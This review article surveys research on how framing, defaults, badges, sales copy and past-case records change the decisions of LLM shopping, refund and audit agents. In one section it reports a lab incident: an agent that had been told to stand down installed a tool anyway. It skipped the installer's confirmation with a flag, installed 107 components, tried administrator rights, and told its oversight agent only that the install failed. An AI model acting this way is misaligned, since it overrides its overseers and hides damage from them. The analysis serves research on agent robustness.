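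All 65 requests were also borderline cases, which the model sometimes approved and sometimes refused when nothing changed. The researchers wrote 310 requests designed to be difficult and kept those that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four trial runs. The 41.7-point effect was therefore measured on about a fifth of an already difficult set, and the effect on a typical day's requests would surely be smaller.

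It is unclear how much less the records affect requests outside the selection. For 72 of these requests, switching the records moved the approval rate by 4.0 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. But these requests were tested only with near-copies of other requests, which also had a small effect on borderline requests (11.5 points in the same test). Results from GPT-5.6 Luna provide some evidence that past cases can change even decisions that are consistent without them. Without past cases, the model decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six runs, yet near-copies of those 45 requests still moved its approval rate on them by 27.2 points.

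The model received the past cases as a lookup result, as an agent would, but the researchers scripted the lookup and the model only had to answer. An agent that could search again or refer the request to a person might behave differently.

### When it is right to follow a source

Following past decisions is often correct, because a shop should treat similar customers alike and a written policy can leave room for judgement. Steam's policy, as paraphrased, says that staff will review a late request but not how they will decide. Honest records of earlier reviews would be the best available evidence of how staff decide, and an agent that ignored those records would do its job worse.

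Accurate records of past cases may also help a model apply a rule correctly. Yao and colleagues wrote 24 cases that each had a definite answer, such as whether a return falls within a 14-day limit. DeepSeek got 79.9% right without any past cases, 93.8% with three correctly recorded ones, and 81.2% with three wrongly recorded ones. The difference between correct and wrong records wasn't statistically clear, so this is only weak evidence that past cases can help.

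Following the altered Steam records is harder to defend. One shows a refund for in-game currency, although the policy rules out such refunds entirely. A careful employee might think the record was a mistake, or might conclude that the shop is more generous than its policy. Either way, the conflict is a reason to ask a manager. One possible safeguard against such errors is to have a model decide stored cases again before an agent sees them.

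One-sided evidence can also be right. Agrawal and colleagues contrast asking for the US corporate tax rate with asking what small business owners think of tax policy. The first question has one correct answer, and good sources should agree on it, while a fair answer to the second should include the disagreement among owners. If every reliable record shows that the manufacturer has recalled the kettle, the refund agent shouldn't search for two documents that contradict it. Yang and colleagues used only questions without an accepted answer, so a strong lean in their results is easier to call a fault.

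### Signs that a model follows too far

The clearest sign of a framing effect is a decision that changes when the documents have gained no information. For example, repeating a table under the same username or moving a document within the context adds no information. *RAG-Stress* (2026) starts with questions a model can already answer correctly, edits one statement in a document to support a wrong answer, and checks whether the model adopts it. Across fifteen models and search agents, they adopted the wrong answer most often on average when the edited evidence came last, and least often when it was in the middle.

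In one example from the same work, the model kept its correct answer, the video game *Tomb Raider*, when a mild instruction told it to use the documents, but switched to *Uncharted* when the instruction was strict. The developer who wrote the strict instruction would share the blame for that mistake.

A tester also needs cases in which the documents should change the decision. A model that always ignored its sources would pass every test for relying on them too much, but it would be useless for handling refunds.

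Asking a model which document swayed it is unreliable. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 70B named, for each of 200 questions, the document whose removal would change its decision most. When the researchers removed each document in turn, they found that the model had been right on only 26% of the questions. Wan and colleagues had found the same weakness in older models, whose ratings of how convincing a paragraph was bore little relation to its win rate. An agent's explanation that it refused a refund because of the written policy is therefore weak evidence that past cases played no part, and rerunning the request without those cases is a better check.

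## Defaults, endorsements and sales copy when an agent chooses

Online shops steer customers with preselected options, expert endorsements, badges and sales copy, and agents that shop for people encounter the same devices. Many of these add a fact, but it isn't obvious that a verb like "claims" in a refund note does. An agent that buys the product an expert recommends may be using the recommendation as evidence, so a large effect doesn't by itself show that the agent made a mistake.

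### When the default is a good bet

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had eight models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses a basket of prizes. Baskets hold different numbers of each type of prize, and each type is worth a stated number of points. Before choosing, the player can spend 2 points to see how many prizes of one type a basket holds, and can do this as often as they like. In half of the trials, the game starts by offering a default basket, which the player can accept or decline.

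People chose that basket in 51% of trials when the game didn't offer it as a default and 88% when it did. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini chose it about as often as people did when it wasn't offered as a default, and in about 100% of trials when it was.

The default was the basket that would earn the most points if every prize were worth the same, and the instructions said so. Taking it was therefore a good bet, and doesn't show that the models were too easily led. With a default, GPT-4o Mini's average earnings rose from 143 points to 180, while people's rose from 161 to 175. Perfect play earns about 184.

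The trials with a poor default or suggestion matter most, because a careful player and one who accepts everything behave the same way when the default is best. Most of the models readily accepted defaults even when another basket was better. This is partly understandable, since finding the better basket required paying to look, and people also accepted good and poor defaults equally often.

Suggestions are a better test. In some trials, the game began by suggesting one of six baskets, picked at random, and revealing part of its contents for free. People took the suggested basket in 37% of these trials, while the eight models tested, all now old, took it in 62% to 99%. This lowered their scores. In trials without a suggestion, GPT-4o had matched people's earnings of about 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172 points, but no model averaged more than 159. When the suggestion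 came after the player had chosen, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o often switched to the new basket even when it was worse than the one they had. The Claude, Gemini and o3-Mini models were less affected by late suggestions.

### Preselected groceries

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models in a working web shop. In the experiment, 3,600 agents bought groceries for a meal with friends. Each agent chose one of two products in each of six categories, such as milk, pasta and coffee beans, for a total of 21,600 choices. The agents ran on six models, half of them with reasoning turned off and half with reasoning effort set to high.

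A third of the agents saw the products with no nudge. Another third saw one product in each category already selected. The rest saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers favoured one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the rest, so an agent that ignored the nudge would pick the favoured product about 50% of the time, even if it consistently preferred one brand.

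Agents without reasoning kept the default in about 92% of choices, and agents with high reasoning kept it in about 86%. For the satisfaction label, the figures were about 96% and 98%. Without reasoning, an agent bought a given product about 92% of the time when it was the default and about 8% when its rival was, a framing effect of 84 percentage points. With high reasoning, the effect was 72 points.

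The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Kept the default: no reasoning | Kept the default: high reasoning | Chose the labelled product: no reasoning | Chose the labelled product: high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | almost 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
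| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | almost 100% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total fall in acceptance of defaults. Reasoning eliminated the default's effect on that model, but the other five models' acceptance fell by only about 4 points on average. A developer who turns up reasoning to protect an agent from defaults may therefore gain very little protection, depending on the model.

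Halimeh and colleagues also compared the larger model from each company with the smaller one. Defaults influenced the smaller models more, while the satisfaction label influenced the larger ones more. Reasoning reduced the effect of defaults mainly in the larger models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed. It increased the effect of the label mainly in the smaller models, perhaps because the larger ones were already choosing the labelled product almost every time. These patterns are tentative because the researchers had not predicted them and tested only three models of each size.

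### Did reasoning make the agents worse?

Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning redirects an agent's susceptibility instead of removing it. We could also read the same numbers as an improvement in how agents treat both customer satisfaction labels and defaults. High customer satisfaction is a much stronger reason to buy a carton of milk than the shop having already ticked the box for it. A shopper who thought harder ought to give the label more weight and the default less, which is what the agents did on average when they reasoned.

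The researchers assigned the labels arbitrarily, but the agents couldn't know that. In a real shop, the label might be accurate, or the shop might put it on its most profitable milk. The experiment can't show whether the agents would tell these cases apart.

Keeping the default is harder to defend, because the user had asked the agent to learn about the products and select the one it preferred in each category. An agent that keeps nearly everything the shop preselected either found no reason to prefer an alternative or did not compare the products.

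The stakes here were low, since both products in each pair were presumably acceptable. A refund screen that opened with "refuse" already selected would be more worrying. The grocery results don't show whether an agent would leave "refuse" selected when the shop's policy clearly called for a refund, but they are a good reason to test it.

### Ten sentences on a product page

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested a wider range of cues on 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Their software, ABxLab, sits between an agent and a website and edits each page before the agent sees it. The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and is told to add the best product to the cart. The products are in the same category, with ratings no more than 10 percentage points apart and prices within 50% of each other. The trial ends when the agent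 adds a product or has taken ten actions.

ABxLab inserts a sentence below one product's title, or leaves both pages alone. The ten sentences were:

| Type | Inserted sentence, in substance | What a shopper learns if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Leading experts highly recommend this product | Unnamed experts like it |
| Authority | It is the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site | Reviewers preferred it to its rivals |
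| Social proof | It is a best seller | Many people bought it |
| Social proof | More than 50,000 customers have bought it | The same, with a number |
| Scarcity | It is available only for the next hour, so buy now | When to buy, but nothing about quality |
| Scarcity | It is a limited edition | Very little |
| Negative | A newer version is available | This one may be out of date |
| Negative | It is a final sale, with no returns | A bad purchase would cost more |
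| Incentive | It qualifies for free shipping | The total price is lower |
| Incentive | Buy one, get one free | Anyone who wants two pays half as much for each |

Most of these sentences give the shopper information it can use to choose. The two incentives aren't nudges in the usual sense, because they change what the buyer gets for the money. ABxLab therefore mainly measures how much weight agents give to short, unverified claims, rather than whether they respond to a change of wording alone.

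For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each from the same pairs of products. The table shows how much an inserted sentence raised the chance of a product being chosen, in percentage points. For the two negative sentences, it shows the increase for the other product. The researchers also ran the experiment on pairs with equal ratings, then again after editing the prices to match.

| Chooser | Ordinary pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
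|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5's other preferences explain why its figure rises so steeply. In ordinary pairs, it was 61.8 points more likely to choose a product if it had the higher rating, and 24.5 points more likely if it had the lower price. When the ratings were equal, the effect of price grew to 75.5 points. When the prices were equal too, the inserted sentence was one of the few differences left. Cherep and colleagues suggest that many models follow a rough hierarchy, looking first at ratings, then at price, then at anything else. If so, GPT-5 used the sentence mostly to break ties.

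### Were the agents more suggestible than people?

On the ordinary pairs, the only ones people saw, the effect was 13.4 points for GPT-5 and 9.9 points for people. That gap is small, especially as the human figure comes from only 30 people. Effects of this size are of the same order as the modest average effects in human trials of nudges. GPT-5's 53.3 points should not be compared with the human figure, because it comes from pairs with the same rating and price. People might also rely heavily on an expert's recommendation when choosing between two such products.

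In ordinary pairs, eight of the 17 models responded to the inserted sentences more than people did, and nine responded less. Cherep and colleagues describe the agents' biases as exceeding people's on every dimension they measured. That is a fair summary of some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, but not of how the models responded to the inserted sentences in general.

Agents and people differed more in how they used ratings. For 14 of the models, a higher rating made a product 34 to 81 percentage points more likely to be chosen. For people, the increase was 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The size of an advantage made little difference to the agents. Once one product was clearly cheaper, for example, lowering its price further had only a modest effect. Most users would probably want their agent to take ratings seriously, but a user who cares about good value might not want a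 small difference in rating to determine the choice.

The effect varied a great deal from sentence to sentence. The Wirecutter recommendation had the largest average effect on the models, followed by the free second item and the best-seller claim. The Wirecutter recommendation also seems to account for much of the effect on people. When ratings and prices were equal, all ten sentences had a statistically significant effect on average, including the two about scarcity, which contain almost no information about the product.

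A smaller test with three products instead of two gave similar results for six of the models. The inserted sentence shifted Claude Sonnet 4's choices by 25 points and GPT-5's by 9.5 points, while ratings had the largest effect.

### Badges that outweigh price

An agent that uses a badge only to break a tie does its user no harm. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how agents weigh badges against things their users care about, such as price. They built a mock shop called ACES, where an agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and adds one to the cart. Across eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges.

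They then fitted a standard model of choice for each agent. Each product j gets a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for its own appeal. The probability that the agent chooses it is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. If a badge adds β to a product's score, it multiplies the product's odds by e^β. For Claude Sonnet 4, β was 1.06 for the badge "Overall Pick", so the badge multiplied the odds by about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, and the badge would raise these to 2.9 to 9, a chance of 24%.

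The table applies the same calculation to each badge, for a product that starts with a 10% chance:

| Badge | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Only a few remaining | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The agents counted an endorsement from the shop in a product's favor and an advertisement slightly against it. The scarcity badge had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and slightly deterred Gemini. An experienced shopper might react similarly.

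The size of the response to "Overall Pick" is harder to justify. Few users would want to pay double for a stapler because the shop had endorsed it, without knowing how the shop chose. Yet according to the fitted model, a seller with this badge could raise its price by 65% without losing sales from GPT-4.1, by 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, and by 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures may extrapolate too far, since the researchers kept their price changes small enough not to transform the market, but they suggest that a badge can do far more than decide between otherwise equal products.

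### Claims of evidence and sales pressure

In *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), three models chose which skincare products to recommend from well-known brands, such as CeraVe, and brands the researchers had invented. When ten products had identical specifications and only one had a familiar name, the models recommended that one in all 670 valid trials.

This preference was strong, but like the sentences in ABxLab, the brand name mostly mattered when the products were otherwise nearly equal. When the models chose between two products, the unknown brand needed a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star, estimated by interpolation, to win half the time. Across trials with varied specifications, the brand name explained 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, compared with 82.4% for rating, price and reviews.

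Chu and Hou then kept the specifications identical and added sales copy to the unknown brand's description. Without the copy, it won about 4% of contests. The table shows how often it won with each type:

| Type of copy | What it says | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Dermatologists helped to develop it, and a clinical trial of 120 people supports it | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
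| Social proof | It has thousands of positive reviews, and 92% of users saw an improvement in four weeks | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Anchoring | Formulas like this usually cost two or three times as much | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Scarcity | It comes in batches of 500 and often sells out within days | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Loss aversion | Without proper moisturising, skin suffers damage that builds up | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

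Copy that looked like evidence worked far better than sales pressure, roughly as it would on a sensible but trusting reader. A successful clinical trial is a reason to prefer a moisturiser, while a small batch size isn't. The "social proof" copy also includes a claim about how well the product works, so its success doesn't show that popularity alone sways the models.

The trial was fictional, however, so this tests false information more than framing. Mentioning the trial had the same effect as a real improvement of about 0.17 stars or a 15% discount, and it costs a seller nothing. The models only gave recommendations and couldn't look up the trial, so we can't tell whether an agent with a search tool would have checked it.

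Stronger claims had opposite effects on GPT-4o-mini and Claude. One version of the copy mentioned a partnership with a Stanford laboratory, a journal article, an award and the approval of 97% of dermatologists. With this version, GPT-4o-mini chose the unknown brand 92.5% of the time, up from 69%, but Claude's rate fell from 55% to 9%. Claude may have treated the longer list as implausible.

Another experiment put ten brands in competition, one familiar and nine unknown. When one unknown brand used the authority copy, the familiar brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine used it, the familiar brand's share recovered to 93.8%. This is surprising if the models treated the copy as evidence, because the familiar brand was then the only one not citing a clinical trial. The copy may have worked partly by making one product stand out. The models may also have discounted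 the claim, as a careful reader would, because all nine brands reported a trial of 120 people with the same result. Giving each brand a different trial would help to separate these explanations.

### Honest rewriting

Sales copy can sway a shopping agent without making false claims. Allouah and colleagues asked a model to rewrite one product's description in each category to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features, and then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

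The rewrites made no statistically significant difference in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and agent. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9 to 24 points, and the largest was for a phone cover when Gemini was the agent.

Of the shopping results, this comes closest to a test of framing in ordinary text, but it doesn't isolate framing. The rewriting model had information about which competing products sold well. It also had a list of the product's features, so it may have added true details that the original description left out. Agents may therefore have responded to new information rather than to changes in framing, such as livelier adjectives.

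### Where the product appears

A product's position on a page can affect whether an agent chooses it, even when nothing else about the product changes. In the ACES shop, where researchers shuffled positions at random, all three agents favoured the top row. The fitted statistical model implies that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one at the bottom right 4.5% of the time. Moving that product to second place in the top row would raise the figure to about 27%. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude preferred the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right.

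The models favor different columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top row when Google replaced a preview version with the official release. A preference for the top row could be a sensible habit, since real shops often put more relevant products first, but that doesn't explain either finding. The position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so they don't depend on how a model processes images. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce them.

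ABxLab found a similar pattern with only two products. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the one it viewed first, whatever else the page contained. Few of the other models showed a clear order effect in ordinary pairs. When the ratings were equal, 13 of the 17 did, and 12 of those preferred the product they viewed second. When prices were equal too, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product was 47 points, nearly as large as its response to the inserted sentences. People showed no clear order effect, but they saw only ordinary pairs.

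Choosing the second of two tied products doesn't hurt the user, so Allouah and colleagues also tested cases with one right answer. They showed agents eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials, GPT-4.1 in about 15%, and the older GPT-4o in 71.7%. When one listing was 1% cheaper instead, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 9% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. These mistakes were small, and they became rarer when the differences were larger. The researchers didn't test reasoning models, which might do better.

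### Which effects are mistakes

One could object to much of the evidence in these studies that the agent was using information, or had to break a tie somehow. This is a good objection to GPT-5's 53.3 points, the response to the customer satisfaction label and much of the success of evidence-like sales copy. In each case, the products were otherwise equal or nearly so, and the cue would have been a fair reason to choose one if it had been true, so the problem with such an agent is that it trusts sellers too readily.

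The objection is weakest against order effects, at least when one product is better, and against the random suggestions in the basket game, because the models that followed them scored fewer points. It is probably also weak against the near-total acceptance of defaults in the grocery shop, although nobody measured whether this harmed the user.

A free second item is a good offer on biscuits, but most people who ask an agent for a video projector want only one. Cherep and colleagues compared the two kinds of product and found that, with ratings and prices equal, the offer had an effect of 58 points on consumables such as cheese and chocolate, and 49 points on durable goods such as cameras and mirrors. A spare camera could have some value as a gift, but a shopper who thought about what the user needed would surely show a wider gap than 9 points, so part of the effect on durable goods looks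 like a response to the wording of the offer itself.

A better test would vary how much evidence the cue provides and check whether the agent responds. Researchers could attribute the same endorsement to an independent reviewer or to the seller, whose word should carry less weight. They could also adapt the coin-toss test used with people by telling the agent that chance decided which product got the badge. ABxLab comes closest to such a test. Its agents largely stopped following expert recommendations when told that the user distrusted them. This shows that the agents can obey a stated preference, but it is little evidence of whether they can judge for themselves when to trust a recommendation.

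## From a changed judgement to a changed action

A shopping agent that trusts a badge too much makes its mistake in a single choice. Many agents do longer jobs, with several lookups and decisions before anything irreversible happens, and these extra steps could weaken or strengthen the effect of wording. Suppose the word "claims" makes the refund agent more doubtful about the kettle. The agent still pays if it then opens the customer's photograph and sees a scorched element, but if the doubt leads it to skip the photograph, the customer loses her refund.

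Small effects can also add up. An agent with a 2% chance of making a mistake at each of ten steps will make at least one in 18% of jobs. If slanted text doubles the chance at each step, the figure rises to 34%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nothing catches a mistake, which is rarely true of real jobs. Only experiments on whole tasks can show how much the effects add up in practice, and there are still few of them.

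### Knowing and doing

A model's answers do not always match its actions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between a model's predictions and its behaviour as an agent the "knowing-doing gap". In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, find its way through a maze drawn in text. In three of its failures, the model walked into a wall even though its answer to a separate question correctly stated that the way was blocked.

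*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared changes in models' stated views with changes in their choices. Six models answered 51 political questions, on subjects such as gun control, and did tasks in which the choice of tool implied a side. They then read long texts by political and historical figures, or researched such figures on the web, before repeating the same questions and tasks. The table shows how often they changed sides.

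| Model | Answers, after research | Tool choices, after research | Answers, after reading | Tool choices, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.6% | 14.9% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 23.6% | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Grok 4 | 10.8% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.1% | 8.1% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

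After web research, five of the six models changed more of their tool choices than of their answers. A tester who only asked GPT-5 for its opinions would have found almost no change. But some of the changes in tool choice may be noise, because the table counts every difference between the first and second attempts, including any that would have occurred without the reading, and another model had to judge which side each choice implied.

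### What a search result puts in view

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on actions they can't undo. In one of its 16 tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. Two reservations fit the name, so the agent should ask which one the user means. The researchers varied how the search tool presented the second reservation. They tested 36 older agents, then Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows how often agents went ahead with the action across all the tasks.

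| What the search returns | Older agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two, with a count showing two matches | 54% | 0% |
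| Both records | 20% | 0% |

An agent can learn that the request is ambiguous from either a count or a full list, but the older agents went ahead far more often when they saw only the count. When a researcher asked for the count separately, most of the older agents could report it correctly, and most of those that reported it correctly still went ahead in at least a quarter of runs. The newest agents always opened the second record and never went ahead.

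However, even the newest models were affected by where a fact appeared. They usually avoided taking an irreversible action when a note beside the search result said that only the first match was shown. They took the action much more often when this limit appeared only in the search tool's description. The two versions aren't perfectly equivalent, because the note also states that other records may match, while the description leaves the agent to work this out. But the difference in behaviour is almost entirely an effect of prominence.

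The effect of a list depends on the task. In another set of tasks, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder contains one item. A count stopped the older agents about as often as a list did. Among those that reliably acted when the folder was empty, 28% went ahead after a count and 29% after a list. Without the user's false statement, about two-thirds went ahead, whether they saw a count or a list. The statement evidently gave the agents something to check.

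These tasks need only two or three steps. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to notice a problem, but also to act on a bad reading of a document.

### A forwarded thread and 107 components

Cuadros and Maiga describe an incident in which an agent took a long series of actions after reading ordinary text. It happened at a University of Cincinnati research lab that used six agents. The primary agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations and could run any command on the lab's system. An oversight agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

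The head of the lab had given both agents material about a new developer tool. The primary agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had examined the security risks or shown that the lab needed the tool, and the head of the lab agreed to wait. The oversight agent then sent a written order to "stand down", which the primary agent acknowledged.

Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded the primary agent an enthusiastic social media thread about the same tool for discussion, then asked the routine question "Any insights from today?" The agent cited real faults from that day and replied that the lab's systems were brittle and the tool was the solution. The head of the lab answered "continué", meaning "keep talking". The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval", and ran the first command without waiting for a reply.

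| Minutes after the thread arrived | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The agent runs the installer | The installer stops to ask for confirmation |
| 4 | The agent runs it again with a setting that skips the question | It adds 107 components and overwrites the register of the lab's 17 existing ones |
| 6 | The agent tries to set up a login | The system can't find the program it needs |
| 7 | The agent installs that program for the whole machine | The installation succeeds |
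| 9 | The agent tries the login again | It fails because another package is missing |
| 10 | The agent tries to install the package with administrator rights | The system refuses |
| 12 | The head of the lab asks what it is installing and tells it to stop | The agent stops |

The agent treated each obstacle as a technical problem and never as a reason to ask again. Its first report to the oversight agent said that the installation had failed, but not that it was unauthorised. The oversight agent found and removed the machine-wide program the next day, but missed the 107 components and the damaged register. Those were found only in a fuller review three days after the incident.

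### Was it the wording?

Cuadros and Maiga identify six properties of the thread that might have encouraged the agent to act:

| Property | Example from the thread |
|---|---|
| Authority | Google wrote the tool and hosts it in an official repository |
| Fit with the reader's role | It works with the agent's own platform and handles calendars, email and documents |
| Promise of new abilities | "100+ Agent Skills, Right Out of the Box" |
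| Ease | Installation commands to copy and paste |
| Social proof | "the AI agent community is super excited" |
| Momentum | Adoption is happening faster than most people realise |

The first two are useful facts for anyone choosing software, while the excitement and momentum add very little. The installation commands come closest to an instruction, although the thread was for human developers and nobody had asked the agent to run them. Cuadros and Maiga identified these properties afterwards, and they note that most technology announcements share them.

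Their term "ambient persuasion" describes only the sequence of events and doesn't establish that the content caused the action. This agent had several other reasons to install the tool. It had already recommended doing so. Its guidelines told it to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about", but also to "be resourceful before asking". No rule covered software installation, and the instruction to stand down was only a message that nothing enforced. "Continué" was also ambiguous. The agent might have installed the tool even if it had read a dull description of it, or no thread.

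The lab's logs show no comparable installation in the previous two weeks, when the agent had the same access. This is some evidence that something about that day contributed to the installation, but the day also included real system faults and an ambiguous reply.

The agent's existing preference for the tool doesn't rule out an effect of wording either. The lab's records describe the material that prompted the agent's first recommendation as another "hyped social-media thread", so the preference may itself have been a response to slanted text. The oversight agent had also received that material, and it objected. But the two agents ran on different models and had different jobs, so we can't tell why they disagreed.

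Cuadros and Maiga say that isolating the cause would take a controlled experiment. An experimenter could restore a copy of the system to the moment before the thread arrived and replay the conversation many times, using the original thread in some runs, a plain version with the same facts in others, and no thread in the rest. If the agent installed the tool equally often with both versions, the original thread's enthusiastic wording would not be the cause.

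### Persuasion before an unrelated task

In related controlled trials, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether trying to persuade an agent about one subject changes how it does an unrelated job, an effect they call "persuasion propagation". In each trial, an agent gave its view on a controversial claim, then read an argument for the opposite view, a neutral text, or nothing. If it read either text, it then had to commit to a position. Finally, it wrote a program or researched a topic on the web. The main runs used gpt-4.1-nano, a small and now old model.

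The argument had nothing to do with the job and gave the agent no information it could properly use, so any consistent effect on the job would be a mistake.

| Average per run | No text | Neutral text | Persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: seconds spent | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Coding: number of revisions | 6.1 | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| Coding: size of each revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Research: seconds spent | 83 | 61 | 96 |
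| Research: searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Research: pages visited | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Research: websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The persuasive text halved the time spent on coding and lengthened research by 56% compared with the neutral text. Both differences are statistically clear, even though the runs varied widely.

But it is doubtful that persuasion caused them. On most of these measures, the agents that read a persuasive text behaved much like those that read nothing, while the agents that read a neutral text behaved differently. Jeong and colleagues report that persuasion increased the number of websites visited by 16% relative to the neutral text, but agents that read nothing visited slightly more websites than those that read a persuasive text. Something about the neutral conversation may have changed the agents' behaviour instead.

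Agents also behaved broadly the same whether or not the argument changed their view, and those that were easier to persuade showed no reliably larger changes in behaviour. This comparison is weak, though, because the model's views were unstable to begin with. In a separate test, gpt-4.1-nano changed its view and kept the new one in 52% of trials with no persuasive tactic, compared with 63% to 69% with one. Many of the agents that Jeong and colleagues counted as persuaded would probably have changed their answer anyway.

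A more direct manipulation had a clearer effect. Just before a research task, the researchers inserted text saying that the agent believed, disbelieved or was neutral about an unrelated claim. Agents given the "belief" text made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for "disbelief" and 4.3 for the neutral version. So irrelevant text can change how thoroughly an agent works. But the "belief" text reduced searching, while the persuasive argument had increased it relative to the neutral text, so these results are little help in predicting how another text would affect an agent.

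Emotional text has had similarly inconsistent effects. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had small models write a scene that conveyed an emotion such as anger and then play 100 rounds of a card game. Two of the four decks paid more per draw but lost money over time. On average, the scenes did not significantly affect the models' choices. But in some combinations of model and agent design, an angry scene made the agent respond less to losses or settle on a few decks too early.

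### Explanation, documents and pressure in an audit

Text about the job itself can more legitimately influence the outcome, but the agent then has to weigh evidence against opinion. Richard Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, separated the two in a simulated audit. The experiment shows how much a model changes its judgement over two turns with and without a good reason. It does not measure actions, because the models had no tools.

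Each model played an auditor at a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 to cover customers who might not pay, while the audit team estimated that it needed $1.9 million to $2 million. The company's managers explained the shortfall, and the model gave its own estimate. Wang scored the estimates on a scale where 0 was the managers' figure and 100 was the middle of the audit team's range.

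When the models had only the managers' explanation, their average scores ranged from 83 to 100, so they gave the explanation little or no weight. When three documents supported the explanation, including a signed agreement, the estimates moved towards the managers' figure. A second message then reported, without giving a reason, that somebody disagreed with the estimate. The table compares the effect of the documents with that of disagreement from the partner in charge of the audit, for eight of the twelve combinations of model and reasoning setting.

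| Model | Points moved by documents | Extra points moved by the partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 29 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 58 | 67 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, with reasoning | 46 | 22 |

The last column shows how far the estimates moved, in either direction, beyond the movement that followed a neutral request to confirm the estimate. For Astra and Sol, this extra movement is too small to distinguish from zero. Opus's estimates moved about ten times as far in response to the documents as to the partner's opinion, while Haiku's moved further in response to the opinion. In a shop using a model like Haiku, a supervisor's unexplained "too generous" might sway the model more than the customer's photograph.

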